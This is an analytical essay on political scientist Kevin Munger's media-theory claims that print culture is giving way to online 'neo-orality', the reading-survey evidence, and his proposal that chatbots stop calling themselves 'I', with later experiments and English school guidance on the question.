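# Kevin Munger on generative AI, media ecology and the decline of print culture

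## Who Kevin Munger is and the media theory he uses

Kevin Munger is a political scientist who studies digital media. In his essays, he makes a much larger claim than in his academic papers. He argues that mass reading and writing made liberal democratic culture possible, that this culture is giving way to a new kind of oral culture online, and that generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request) must be understood as part of the change. His vocabulary comes from media ecology, the study of communication technologies as environments that shape how people think and organise, whatever messages they carry. He draws mainly on the twentieth-century writers Marshall McLuhan, Walter Ong, Neil Postman and Vilém Flusser.

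Munger trained as a quantitative researcher. His CV lists degrees in mathematics and economics, a doctorate in politics from New York University (2018) and five years at Pennsylvania State University. Since 2024 he has worked at the European University Institute in Florence, whose website lists him as Assistant Professor and Chair of Computational Social Science, the field that studies society through large digital datasets. He has run experiments on racist harassment on Twitter and on clickbait headlines. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), he analyses fifteen years of data from political channels and argues that audiences help to make the videos they watch. He also studies how quickly findings about the internet go out of date, which may help explain why he took up media theory. In his first post for the group blog Crooked Timber, he doubted that conditions now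 stay stable long enough for ordinary social science, and wrote that his method in recent years had been to read the postwar critics of technology.

He has written a newsletter, Never Met a Science, since the start of the pandemic. No single book sets out his argument about reading, writing and AI. It is spread over short pieces and talks, chiefly these:

- 20 December 2022, Crooked Timber: *“The Discourse” is the Cybernetic Event Horizon of Human Freedom*, on Twitter as Flusser might have seen it.
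- May 2023, Crooked Timber: a proposal about the pronouns that large language models should use. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt.)
- October 2024, Crooked Timber: a further post on the subject.
- January 2025, Never Met a Science: *in the belly of the MrBeast*, on the YouTube creator MrBeast.
- 14 July 2025, Crooked Timber: *Attention is All You Need*, on mass literacy and what it cost.
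- 13 October 2025: New Models' *Unlocked NM Talkcore*, a podcast interview of about 70 minutes.
- 2026, Asterisk magazine, issue 15: *Saving Academics from Themselves*, on universities and AI.
- 2026, Never Met a Science: *we need to talk*, which grew out of his talk at a symposium on "the new orality" in Amsterdam, listed by Amsterdam Alternative for 16 May.

### What a medium does, whatever it carries

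McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English, gave the field its slogan, "the medium is the message". By a technology's message he meant the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings into human life, rather than the content it carries. Railways produced new kinds of cities and work whether the wagons held coal or fruit. Similarly, someone who studies only the contents of books will miss how the private, silent reading of identical copies changed readers.

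Munger used McLuhan's slogan to answer an article by Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. Klein described attention as a common resource that people can exhaust, and the newspaper put a notice on the article saying that it would take more than ten minutes to read. Readers learned from that notice to budget their attention before they read anything Klein had to say about it.

McLuhan bases his history of media on the senses. In Munger's summary, people before print lived in a culture of the ear, where everything arrives at once, and the printing press replaced it with the line of text that the eye follows. Electronic media then reversed some of this. In *The Internet has an Oral Culture*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao puts the print period at about 500 years and uses McLuhan's verb "retribalize" for what came after it. A commenter on Munger's 2022 post, Alex SL, asked how speech could be any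 less linear than writing when a speaker says one word at a time. The words themselves are plainly just as linear in speech, so McLuhan's contrast has to rest on the situation around them. A listener in a crowd hears the speaker, the neighbours and the street together and cannot go back a sentence, while a reader sits apart with one line and can reread it as often as necessary.

Munger offers the Reformation as just about the strongest case the field has that a medium can explain history. Rome sent out Catholic teaching but had no means of hearing a reply until Martin Luther and the printing press forced one on it. The same commenter cited the Albigensian Crusade, the thirteenth-century war against heretics in southern France, as evidence that the Church had to suppress dissent long before print. Printing therefore cannot explain why people dissented, but it may explain why Luther's dissent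 lasted and spread, which is a smaller claim and easier to defend.

In the 2025 post, Munger says he thinks all four of his theorists agree that writing is neither natural nor innocuous. On this view, writing is a necessary condition for liberal, democratic, Enlightenment culture, and only mass literacy together with cheap books and newspapers can carry that culture beyond an elite. Because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, the many literate societies that were neither liberal nor democratic do not count against it. A theorist can also agree about the effect of print without admiring it. McLuhan, for example, thought that literacy had left Western people aloof and dulled every sense but sight.

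Postman, an American critic of television, admired print. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) he wrote that print culture trains people to follow and check a sustained argument, while television culture turns news, politics and religion into entertainment. Munger takes from him the distinction between George Orwell's bad future, in which the state suppresses information, and Aldous Huxley's, in which nobody needs to because people no longer notice it.

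### Speech before writing and speech after it

Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar who had studied under McLuhan, went into far more detail about the mind. His *Orality and Literacy* (1982) begins with primary orality, the culture of people who have no writing. Such people cannot look anything up. They lose any thought they do not repeat in a memorable form, so they think in rhythms, proverbs and set phrases, repeat important things, and keep practical knowledge in stories. Their memory also adjusts to the present. Ong's example is the Gonja of northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a tradition in which the founder of the state had seven sons, one for each of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the founder was said to have had five sons. The tellers need not have lied, since they had no older version to compare with their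 own.

Writing preserves the older version. In *The Return to Orality*, an essay on Ong's recent popularity, Marz lists some of the habits that Ong traced to writing. People came to see the past as something they could look up in records. Writers learned to imagine readers who were not in the room. Once print became dominant, people began to place themselves in abstract, measured time and to regard words as property, which led to copyright.

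Secondary orality is Ong's term for the spoken culture of the telephone, radio and television, which could not exist without writing. A newsreader, for example, talks to millions of people from a script. McLuhan had called the same technologies "post-literate", a word Ong avoided because he did not believe that speech and writing replace each other. Marz recounts, for instance, that medieval teachers lectured on texts and then examined their students aloud.

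Munger calls the present "neo-orality", or sometimes "digital orality", meaning an online culture in which even text works like talk. This is a substantive disagreement with Ong. In 2026 Munger praises him as offering "a prescient picture of the past", meaning that Ong saw the near future accurately but events have since overtaken him. Yet Ong lived to see people typing to each other online, and he declined to call it oral. In a 1996 interview that Marz quotes, he pointed out that such writing reaches people through the eye, and he suggested calling it "secondary literacy". Ong could not have known TikTok, but he had considered typed conversation, and a reader can accept his account of oral minds without accepting neo-orality.

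### Image, text and technical image

Flusser is the least known of the four in English, and Munger is most attached to him. He fled Prague in 1939 and reached Brazil by way of London. He became a newspaper columnist in São Paulo without finishing a degree, and left Brazil in 1972, during the military dictatorship. Ong divides history by speech and writing, while Flusser divides it by the kinds of surface and line people use to picture the world.

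Traditional images, such as paintings, come first. The eye wanders over the surface and returns to where it started, and Flusser thought that people who live among such images expect the world to move in cycles too. He called this magical thinking. Linear text breaks the scene into a row of signs to be read in one direction, and people who read and write this way come to see events as a sequence of causes and consequences. In *Does Writing Have a Past?*, an interview with the art historian Martha Schwendener, Wiebe (2026) stresses that, for Flusser, writing not only passed history on but also produced the kind of mind that arranges events into a history.

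Technical images are pictures that machines make, such as photographs, film, television and satellite pictures. They resemble paintings, but they come after text and depend on it, since nobody could have built a camera without texts on optics and chemistry. Viewers easily forget this and treat the picture as a window, when it is the output of a design. Schwendener says that Flusser, late in his life, also began to speak of "synthetic" images, for a world of computers and automation in which there may be no human operator.

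Flusser called the machine and everything around it an apparatus, meaning a system, such as a camera or a platform, that programs the people who operate it. A photographer seems to choose freely, but can choose only among the pictures the camera can take, and so carries out possibilities that its makers built in. His term for a person in this position was functionary. Schwendener extends the point to social media, where users who do not understand the program buy, like and hate whatever it induces them to. The program is hard to understand because an apparatus is usually a black box, which *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal Flusser Studies, defines as a system accessible only at its input and output. Flusser placed his hope in artists, who find ways to make a machine do something outside its program.

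Flusser had a parallel account of communication, in which discourse transmits information, dialogue produces it, and a healthy society keeps the two in balance. Writing in 1985, he thought that discourse had come to dominate, and he compared the age of broadcasting to the late medieval Church. Alex SL objected to this account as well, arguing that new information comes from observing the world and that two people in conversation only pass on what each already has. This objection relies on the everyday sense of "information". Flusser meant any improbable arrangement that people impose on a world tending towards disorder, and two people who pool what they know can reach an arrangement that neither would have found alone. But his theory explains little about how facts get into the conversation, which is a serious omission for a political scientist who uses it.

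Flusser argued in *Does Writing Have a Future?* that writing has no future. He expected images and computer code to replace the alphabet, and accordingly issued the text in 1987 on a floppy disk. According to Schwendener, he regarded the later printed edition as a failure. Floppy disks have since become obsolete, and people read the text as a book.

Munger gives several reasons for preferring Flusser as a guide to the present. He calls Flusser the missing link between media theory, continental philosophy and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. McLuhan had written about the senses, and Flusser added the hand, with which people act on the world and leave information in it. This suits platforms better than a theory of audiences does, because Postman's television viewer only sits and watches, while a Twitter user types things that become material for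 the system. Flusser also wrote about artificial intelligence. He foresaw an unpleasant choice between making machines more human and making humans more like apparatuses. Munger saw both happening in December 2022, when Twitter users were repeating each other and ChatGPT was a few weeks old. Flusser did not despair, however. He thought other people were the most interesting thing in the world, and he wanted them, rather than technicians, to reprogram communication.

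Munger sometimes credits Flusser with more foresight than he had. He admires the "uncanny accuracy" of Flusser's sentence about unwanted information being reabsorbed and strengthening the sender, and applies it to people who post ChatGPT's mistakes online and so help its makers correct them. But the sentence would fit television ratings equally well. Flusser's concepts also don't match Ong's exactly. In his 2026 essay, Munger assigns "eternal return", the sense that the same things come round for ever, to oral culture, whereas Flusser assigns it to images. Munger himself combined Ong's theory of oral culture with Flusser's theory of images.

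### The sailor in the whirlpool and the men of the book

Munger takes his method from McLuhan. In the preface to *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), McLuhan borrowed Edgar Allan Poe's story of a sailor who escapes a giant whirlpool by studying how it moves, with detachment and even amusement. Munger recommends that anyone facing the present media also observe first, because action without understanding only draws people further in. In his retelling, the sailor keeps hold of a plank while his brother lets go, swims against the current and drowns. In Poe's story, though, the brother dies clinging to the boat, and the sailor survives because he notices that cylindrical objects sink more slowly, ties himself to a water cask and jumps. Poe's version supports observation more strongly than Munger's does, but it gives less support to holding on.

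Munger also notes that the theorists were mostly serious believers in religions founded on a book: McLuhan was a convert to Catholicism, Ong a Jesuit, and Flusser deeply engaged with Jewish thought. Critics therefore accuse media ecologists of conservatism, and Munger concedes that in practice they are right. He explains that these writers insist on the primacy of the human body, which is easiest for someone who believes that God designed it.

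A theory can be correct whatever its inventor's reasons for liking it, but the theorists' religious background is a reason to suspect a bias in what they noticed. People shaped by scripture and commentary are more likely to see what a society loses when it stops reading closely than what others gain. Alex SL made a political version of this complaint in 2022, objecting that an intellectual was telling millions of people they were communicating wrongly when they could, for the first time, address ministers, experts and journalists directly.

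Munger accepts part of the label. In the 2022 post he wrote that the liberal project cannot succeed without a conservative pole, and that democratic institutions desperately need communication technology to slow down. But he does not want to restore the old order, or at least does not believe anyone can. By 2026 he was calling the wish to revive literary culture tempting and hopeless. The label fits Postman best and Flusser worst, since Flusser expected the alphabet to disappear and tried to publish accordingly.

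## The claim that print culture is giving way to a new orality

Print culture costs a great deal to keep up. In *Attention is All You Need*, his post of July 2025, Munger describes mass literacy as a bargain between young people and the society that schools them, and he thinks the young no longer have a reason to keep their side of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Writing is a technology that people have to learn, and learning it changes them.
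2. Liberal democratic culture needed writing to emerge and mass literacy to spread.
3. Mass literacy is expensive. Somebody has to pay for teachers and schools, and young people give up years that they could have spent on something else.
4. Until the end of the twentieth century the price was worth paying, because people had to read to find their way around society and to follow most media.
5. Young people now communicate online all the time with almost no instruction, much as small children learn to talk by being around people who talk. They can see that they don't need to read long texts in order to communicate.

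He concludes that literary culture is collapsing, "faster with each new generation".

In this account, nobody is trying to defend liberal democracy or destroy it. Teenagers looked for symbols in *Lord of the Flies* because they would need to read as adults, and this also produced a public that could follow a long argument. Once people no longer need to read, that benefit disappears too, however valuable it still is to everyone else. An economist would call it a positive externality and expect people to supply too little of it when they have no private reason to supply any.

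### From reading to liberal democracy

The usual explanation of why liberal culture needed writing is that a reader can judge a written claim in private, without the speaker's presence or the pressure of a crowd, and notice whether it is coherent. According to Longreads' *Is the Decline of Reading Poisoning Our Politics* (2025), private reading makes people more conscious of themselves as individuals, and abstract thinking leads them to rules and rights that apply to everyone, which made science and liberal democracy possible.

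In *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, Munger (2023) argues that the printing press was a necessary condition for the Reformation and then for the Enlightenment. He values reading because liberal democratic institutions happen to depend on it, not as a good in itself, and notes that plenty of people have lived happily without it.

Alex SL, the commenter who had disputed Munger's 2022 post, also objected to this one. Alex SL argued that every modern ideology needs a literate society, so one could just as well put writing at the foundation of Marxism or Trumpism, and that China had the printing press but no Reformation. Another commenter, LFC, defended Munger on the ground that liberalism is centrally about individual expression. Alex SL replied that cave paintings are also a means of expression.

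The Chinese example is a weak objection, because Munger claims only that printing is necessary for a liberal mass society. To refute him, a critic would have to find such a society that functioned without reading. The point about Marxism is harder to answer. If all modern politics needs literacy, the decline of literacy threatens all of it, and Munger has not explained why liberalism should suffer most.

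Munger calls writing necessary for liberal culture to emerge and spread. To predict a collapse, he also needs writing to be necessary for that culture's survival, which is a separate claim. Courts and elections might outlast the reading habits that helped to produce them. Munger could reply, with Ong, that habits of mind die with the people who have them, so each generation must acquire them again. He does write that schools put much of their effort into the linear, logical habits that go with writing. This reply is plausible, but it rests on a psychological claim that the history of the Reformation cannot establish.

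Munger's economic argument is also open to doubt. Marz cites the literacy scholar Deborah Brandt, who argued in *The Rise of Writing* (2015) that employers made writing a daily experience for large numbers of people during the twentieth century. Most American workers are now "knowledge workers", who typically spend their days at a keyboard, so a teenager who wants such a job still has a reason to learn. But Brandt also concluded that writing, often under an employer's control, has replaced reading as the main form of literacy, and she considers reading indispensable to liberty. Her work therefore undermines Munger's account of the incentives but partly supports his account of the consequences.

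### What makes online text oral

In the 2025 post, Munger still compared digital culture to Ong's secondary orality, but by 2026, in *we need to talk*, Munger had switched to the term "neo-orality". Neo-orality differs from the secondary orality of broadcasting in that the public answers as well as listens, and much of what it sends is typed. Munger calls this typing oral because people value it more for feeling and "vibe" (the mood that something gives off) than for rationality and precision.

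New Models also use the term "neo-oral". In *NM Reads*, they credit Jacqueline Fendt, an emeritus professor at ESCP Business School in Paris, as the first to define it in their sense, in 2025 papers that describe a shift from democracy to "vibrocacy". Munger says the media theorist Andrey Mir has developed the wider argument most systematically. Mir thinks that "like" buttons and emoji are more primitive than speech, closer to grunts and gestures. Econlib's reviewer found his book "intriguing, but speculative", which seems fair.

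Munger sets out the differences in a table, three rows of which are these:

| | Oral culture | Literary culture | Digital orality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Charisma and anonymity | The individual, Cartesian self | Networked and platformed |
| Authority | Lineage and the elder | Credential, citation and canon | Vibes |
| Characteristic effect | Eternal return: the same stories and seasons | The line: progress and sequence | Intensification |

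He uses "intensification" to mean that everything becomes more of what it already is. The YouTuber MrBeast, for example, makes videos to win viewers and spends the proceeds on bigger videos.

In all three rows, digital orality differs from oral culture about as much as it differs from literary culture. A vibe, for example, has little in common with a village elder. So, unlike some commentators, Munger is not predicting a return to a pre-literate past. But this difference from oral culture also makes the word "orality" less informative than it appears.

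A captioned TikTok video fits the definition easily because somebody talks to the camera, the captions repeat the talk, and viewers answer underneath. But the video also stays available, like a document. In *The Obscure Media Theory That Explains '99% of Everything'*, the journalist Derek Thompson raised this point with Joe Weisenthal of Bloomberg, noting that someone can look up an old TikTok or tweet, whereas nobody could look up a speech before writing existed. Weisenthal replied that digital archives are already disappearing and that people no longer trust pictures.

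A meme fits neo-orality best, and secondary orality would not cover it, since a meme doesn't require speech. It has a few words on a picture that people have seen before, usually with no author they could name, and they pass it on because it feels right. A long Substack essay, such as Munger's own, hardly fits at all. It has a named author, cites other writers and proceeds from one point to the next, so it belongs in the literary column even though a platform delivers it. Neo-orality must then be a claim about what dominates online, since it is plainly false of some online text.

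Munger expects the objection that people are "awash in text", since they may not read monographs but do read microblogs, captions and comments all day. He calls this plausible but mistaken, because memes show people turning text into an oral medium. That argument works for captions, but it doesn't answer a commenter on his essay who pointed out that Substack is much bigger than the old blogosphere and that long-form text is more available than ever. It also doesn't cover the written transactions that Marz describes. Technology companies have replaced spoken transactions, such as phoning for a taxi or a takeaway, with order forms that don't convey a vibe. Munger's better answer to the commenter would be that long-form text can be available without being read.

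### Whether the claim can be tested

How many people still read long texts is a question for social scientists, and Munger is one. He concedes that there "pretty much isn't any evidence" for the change he describes, at least none that meets his profession's standards. He argues that the lack of evidence should not trouble anyone, because the language of scientific evidence makes sense only within literary culture, and a change of this size makes that language useless for describing it.

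If he means this literally, nobody could test or even state the claim. Yet Munger states it in an essay written in the old language, with a table. He notices a similar paradox in Ong, whose careful book would find no readers in the culture it describes, and calls Ong's argument "self-defeating". But a book can be right even if nobody reads it. Similarly, standards of evidence may have developed alongside print and still be good for finding out whether print is in decline.

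A weaker version of the defence is reasonable. Researchers who built their measures for books will miss what people do with memes. Still, by Munger's own account the change is not complete. Scientists still have their surveys and journals, and they should be able to detect a collapse that is already under way. Fewer people should be reading, readers should be getting worse at it, and the young should be changing fastest. Weisenthal, who holds a similar theory, is more willing to take this risk. He likes the mid-century media theorists because they left "testable hypotheses", and he wants the equivalent of what people in finance call out-of-sample data: predictions that somebody made before the events. (His own example is poor. Writers in the 1960s and 1970s noticed telephones interrupting couples in bed, and birth rates are now falling.)

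Munger offers McLuhan's method instead of a test. The method is to observe with amusement, as Poe's sailor does in the whirlpool. Munger thinks people have tried moral indignation about the internet for some time without success. He recommends that they use their own senses rather than leave the interpretation to institutions that are losing influence, and that they look closely at jokes and memes that seem too trivial to study. His table is meant as a map for them.

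This is a good way to come up with ideas but not to test them. Poe's sailor would have drowned if he had been wrong, whereas someone who watches memes faces no such risk and sees only what a platform has selected for their account. Two observers with different feeds could reach opposite conclusions about the culture, and they would need something like a survey to settle the matter.

### What the surveys find

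Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people aged 15 and over to recount everything they did in a 24-hour period. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025) analysed 236,270 of these diaries from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020 because the pandemic had interrupted the interviews. The share of people who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Those who did read spent longer on it, averaging 1 hour 37 minutes in 2023 against 1 hour 23 minutes in 2003. By 2023, people with a postgraduate education were 2.79 times as likely to read on a given day as people with no more than a high school education, and the gap had widened over the period.

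These are large changes in a large sample, but they do not measure exactly what Munger describes. The survey's category of reading includes audiobooks, which a theorist of orality would presumably count as oral. It probably leaves out most blogs and online news, so the diaries cannot be used to check the commenter's point about Substack. The response rate also fell, from 57.8% to 35.8%. Bone and colleagues did not test causes. They mention the theory that digital media displace reading but note that it is disputed.

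The timing of the decline is also a problem for Munger's claim. Bone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reading for pleasure has been declining since the 1940s. In another American survey, the share of 17- and 18-year-olds who read a book or magazine every day fell from 60% in the late 1970s to 16% by 2016. Teenagers were evidently giving up voluntary reading well before the internet could have been the cause, and television, which Postman blamed, is a more likely cause of the early part of the decline. In the diaries, reading fell most steeply among people aged 66 and over, not among the youngest, though the older group still read more than anyone else. Bone and colleagues suggest that this may be because generations who always read less are now growing old.

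*Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* includes time-use data that count online reading, and by this broader measure people under 50 reduced their reading little or not at all between 1986 and 2015. Reading fell by about 18 minutes a day among people aged 50 to 64 and 12 minutes among those over 65. The stability among younger people is only mildly reassuring, because by 2015 Canadians under 50 were reading for roughly 6 to 12 minutes a day, which left little room for a further decline, and the data end before TikTok launched.

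How well people read is a separate question from how often. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. One in five could understand only simple texts or do only basic arithmetic, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, also from the OECD, compares results for the 27 countries and economies that had taken part in an earlier round, in most cases 11 years before. Literacy rose in Finland and Denmark, held steady in 14 places and fell in 11. The losses were mostly among the weakest readers, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths widened in 17 places.

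Some of the decline has other explanations. Populations have aged and migration has grown. When the OECD adjusted for these changes, the falls in Austria and France were no longer statistically significant, though in most countries the adjustment made only a modest difference. Everyone also now took the test on a tablet, whereas about a quarter had used paper before, and the test contained more digital texts. The OECD describes adult literacy as relatively stable since the 1990s.

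Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who use the internet rose from 76% to 93% across the OECD, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024). The United States lost 12 points in literacy and Finland gained 15. If going online were enough to erode literacy, Finland's score should have fallen too. But a good score only shows that someone can find and judge information in a text, not that they ever finish a book.

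The figures fit a narrower claim than Munger's. In the United States, reading for pleasure is becoming the habit of a smaller and better educated minority, and in many rich countries the weakest readers are getting weaker. That would still be serious if, as he thinks, liberal culture depends on literacy reaching beyond an elite.

### The "Great Divide"

Many scholars reject the theory behind the claim, regardless of the survey results. None of the published critics discussed here names Munger, and his direct opponents are the commenters under his posts. In *Oral Residue*, the media scholar Mack Hagood criticizes Thompson, Weisenthal, Mir and James Marriott of the Times, while Marz criticizes the three journalists. But Munger shares enough of the theory they reject for their criticism to apply to him too.

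Critics use the term "Great Divide" for the idea that speech, print and electronic media each produced a different kind of mind. Hagood complains that the idea can explain everything because nothing constrains it. People used it to explain a hopeful present in the 1960s, a gloomy one in the 1980s and the promise of the web in the 1990s, and now they use it to explain the decline of everything. He concedes that it holds some truth. Over the more than ten years he has taught a course on smartphones, his students' screen time has soared while their reading comprehension has declined.

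In *Talking Back to the “The Oral Theory of Everything”*, an episode of Phantom Power, the podcast he usually hosts, Hagood adds a criticism from Raymond Williams's 1974 book on television. Even if the printing press changed history, somebody had to invent it, in a society that already had a use for it. Similarly, TikTok is a particular use of video that a company designed to make money, and people who treat it as the next stage of history will not ask how to design it differently. This criticism applies only partly to Munger. He calls writing a necessary condition, which leaves room for other causes, and in 2023 he quoted McLuhan's remark that nothing is inevitable so long as people are willing to contemplate what is going on. But he also considers a revival of literary culture impossible, and he offers little argument for that.

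Hagood's other main authority is Jonathan Sterne, a scholar of sound whose essays include *The Theology of Sound: A Critique of Orality* (2011). Sterne objected to what he called the audiovisual litany, a set of stock contrasts in which hearing is immediate, emotional and natural, while sight is distant and cold. According to Hagood, Sterne argued that these contrasts are untrue and come from Christian theology. People can close their eyes but not their ears, but a sight can move or surround them just as a sound can. Munger had also noticed the religious background and drew a friendlier conclusion from it. Sterne's argument weakens McLuhan's case more than it weakens the case for neo-orality, which Munger defines by how people use words rather than by which sense takes them in.

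The division into eras is more of a problem for Munger, since his table gives each era a column. Emigh (2019) makes the scholarly objection that there is no sharp divide between orality and literacy, and that writing did not simply replace speech. Ong would have agreed with much of this, and he denied that online text was simply oral. Hagood also says that McLuhan and Ong did little to study people who live in oral cultures. This is a little hard on Ong, who used other people's fieldwork, including the research on the Gonja. Munger illustrates oral culture with a photograph of a village storyteller holding an audience's attention, taken from a 1967 book by McLuhan and Quentin Fiore, and he admits that the exercise is exoticising and, in this case, racialised.

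The psychologist Sylvia Scribner, one of the critics on Hagood's list, had directly tested the idea that writing changes how people think. With Michael Cole she studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn to read and write their own script outside school. Knowing the script improved some specific skills but did not transform how people reasoned in general, and schooling had more effect on how they explained their answers to abstract problems. If that holds elsewhere, Munger is right to worry about young people who see no point in school, but Ong's theory of what writing does to the mind is a poor explanation of why he is right.

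## What language models do to writing

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Munger proposed a law in a keynote speech to computational linguists in Dubrovnik. It would forbid large language models from calling themselves "I" or using "we" to mean themselves and humans together. He published the argument the same month on Crooked Timber as *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*.

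Munger thinks the excitement about ChatGPT began because users felt they were talking to another person. Earlier models already produced fluent text, but people found them awkward to use, while ChatGPT presented itself as a partner in dialogue. He says users who feel this way overestimate how much human intention went into the text and are being "emotionally defrauded". He expected the rule to reduce financial scams too, but emotional fraud worried him more. In his view, a lonely user who feels understood has been cheated even if every sentence in the reply is true.

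Writing also loses value. Printing, photocopying and copy-and-paste each removed some of the writer's personality from the page, and machine-generated text removes more of it. Munger thinks people condemn plagiarism so harshly because they see something sacred in representing oneself in writing. He values writing because it supports liberal institutions, so this part of his argument would no longer apply in a society that didn't depend on writing, though the part about fraud still would.

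Suppose a student asks a chatbot to look over a job application. The chatbot might now reply, "I love your opening, but I think the second paragraph repeats it. Shall we fix it together?" Under the rule, it might reply, "The opening is clear. The second paragraph repeats it. This program can generate a shorter version." The advice is the same, but the second reply no longer seems to come from a friendly colleague with personal tastes.

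Munger wanted chatbot output to look as plainly non-human as a page of Google results, and he suggested that an "intentionally stilted" grammar might help. He also thought the matter was urgent, because he feared that decisions made about chatbots in the summer of 2023 would be as hard to reverse as the internet designers' decision to leave out small payments. Online media have depended on advertising and clickbait ever since that decision.

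### The first objections

Munger acknowledged that a ban on "I" might not be technically feasible, because nobody writes a list of rules that a chatbot must obey. Companies shape its behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. He answered that law creates reality. If the United States passed the ban, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could find a way to comply, withdraw ChatGPT from the country or go to jail.

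A commenter, Jacques Distler, thought Munger had conceded too much and called the change trivial to implement. Enforcement looks harder because, as other commenters pointed out, anyone could build an app on a freely available model, or make a second tool that put the pronouns back. The rule would therefore bind OpenAI but do little to stop a determined swindler, which weakens Munger's hope of reducing financial scams. This problem weakens his main argument less, because a person can form an attachment to an ordinary commercial chatbot that nobody built to steal from them.

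Distler also preferred watermarks, which are hidden patterns that software can detect in machine-generated text. They are surely better for a teacher checking a suspicious essay. Munger did not reply to the comments, but another commenter, J-D, answered that the rule is meant to create psychological distance. A watermark does nothing for someone who is talking to a machine and already knows it. That knowledge may not protect people much. *The Prompt Box is a Minefield* retells how Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

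Alex SL thought most people want humanlike machines, and asked whom Munger could hope to convince. Munger had more or less admitted this in his essay, writing that "we are greedier and lonelier than we are dignified." That explains why he wanted a law and did not rely on users' disgust. But somebody who knowingly enjoys a fiction has not obviously been defrauded, and Munger doesn't say why the state should take it away from them.

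Alex SL also called the proposal cosmetic, arguing that the real problem was a general belief that governments should not regulate such things. Munger had already conceded that the list of problems his reform would leave unsolved was "unending", and he defended it as a first step that would remind people they can act. His defence answers this political complaint but not AnthonyB's point that a company could replace "I recommend" with "ChatGPT recommends" without reducing the machine's authority. Researchers have since tried to test by experiment whether the pronoun matters to readers.

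### What has happened since

The question reached a much larger audience in December 2025, when Kashmir Hill reported for the New York Times on why chatbots use "I". According to an excerpt on the data blog FlowingData, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman noticed the habit in 2023, when ChatGPT refused a request with a first-person apology. He suggested that the reply should say that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. This is a better sentence than any in Munger's essay, and it partly answers AnthonyB's point, because it names the company that made the decision. *Robert* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes the information scientist Lionel Robert, who told the Times that users' dependence is a problem but "it's good for business".

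Others have argued for the same reform. Hermans (2026), in *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*, a column for the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, recommends that regulators start with it because it is technically simple and easy to check. Users now have to keep translating "I" back into "the algorithm", which Hermans compares to pitting olives. Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, put the case to ChatGPT, which generated clumsy alternatives such as "This language model cannot answer that". She replied that most such sentences need no speaker, and that "Try another approach" will do. Cooperman wants a smooth impersonal style, but Munger would have welcomed some clumsiness.

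Official guidance for schools in England now includes something close to the rule, though it is not law. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges, and officials expanded it in January 2026. The department expects products that learners use to avoid "I-statements" such as "I think" and instead describe what the system does. It allows short, clearly marked role-play, such as in language practice. A commenter told Munger in 2023 that film scripts and translations also need an "I", and another proposed quotation marks as the solution.

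The most direct test of the pronoun gives the reform little support. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot that answered 20 questions on cooking, travel, careers and health. Some participants read "Here's what I found" before each answer, and others read "Here's what the system found". The wording made no difference to how human or trustworthy they rated the chatbot. Hearing a synthetic voice read the answers slightly raised the humanness ratings.

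That is good evidence against simply swapping one word for another. But Munger was worried about people who talk to a chatbot at length, and the participants only clicked on questions the researchers had written in advance. The pronoun also appeared in just one stock phrase. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells chatbots, although the study's design looks fair enough.

Other studies suggest that manner counts for more than grammar:

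- *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared chatbots with and without a human photo, a human name and a humanlike style of writing. The style had the most influence on how human the chatbot seemed, though the differences were small.
- Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found across more than 2,000 interactions that people saw a model as more human when it seemed warm and seemed to grasp what they were thinking. Its competence did not predict this.
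- *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike behaviours in models that are now out of date. "I" was far more common than any other sign of personhood, but once the researchers set the pronouns aside, the most frequent behaviours in GPT-4o were those that build a relationship with the user.

A chatbot could keep all this warmth without ever using "I". A stilted style would remove some of it, so Munger's passing suggestion of stilted grammar has better support than his main proposal. There is also some doubt about how far users are deceived. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human to many groups of users but had no significant effect on whether they thought it conscious.

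Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, doubt that England's rule about wording addresses the risk behind it, that children may form unhealthy attachments. They cite Cohn's experiment and another in which adults' wellbeing depended on how much they used a chatbot and how they perceived it. In that second experiment, an expressive voice did no more harm than text. Henkel's maths tutor, Rori, keeps the conversation on maths and passes worrying messages to an adult. The English standards include much the same measures, as well as time limits and a ban on drawing learners into talk about their feelings, so the criticism applies mainly to a pronoun rule used on its own.

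There is also a case for keeping the pronoun. In *What "I" Means, Technically*, the blogger anotherpanacea argues that dialogue needs somebody as the speaker, and that "I" shows users that they can challenge an answer and ask for reasons. The essay also calls the pronoun a product choice that keeps customers engaged, and concedes that a chatbot has nothing to lose by being wrong. It proposes remedies including a stored record of what the chatbot has asserted or promised and a reliable way to reach a human. Without such remedies, the argument somewhat supports Munger's position, because "I" encourages people to hold someone responsible when nobody is there.

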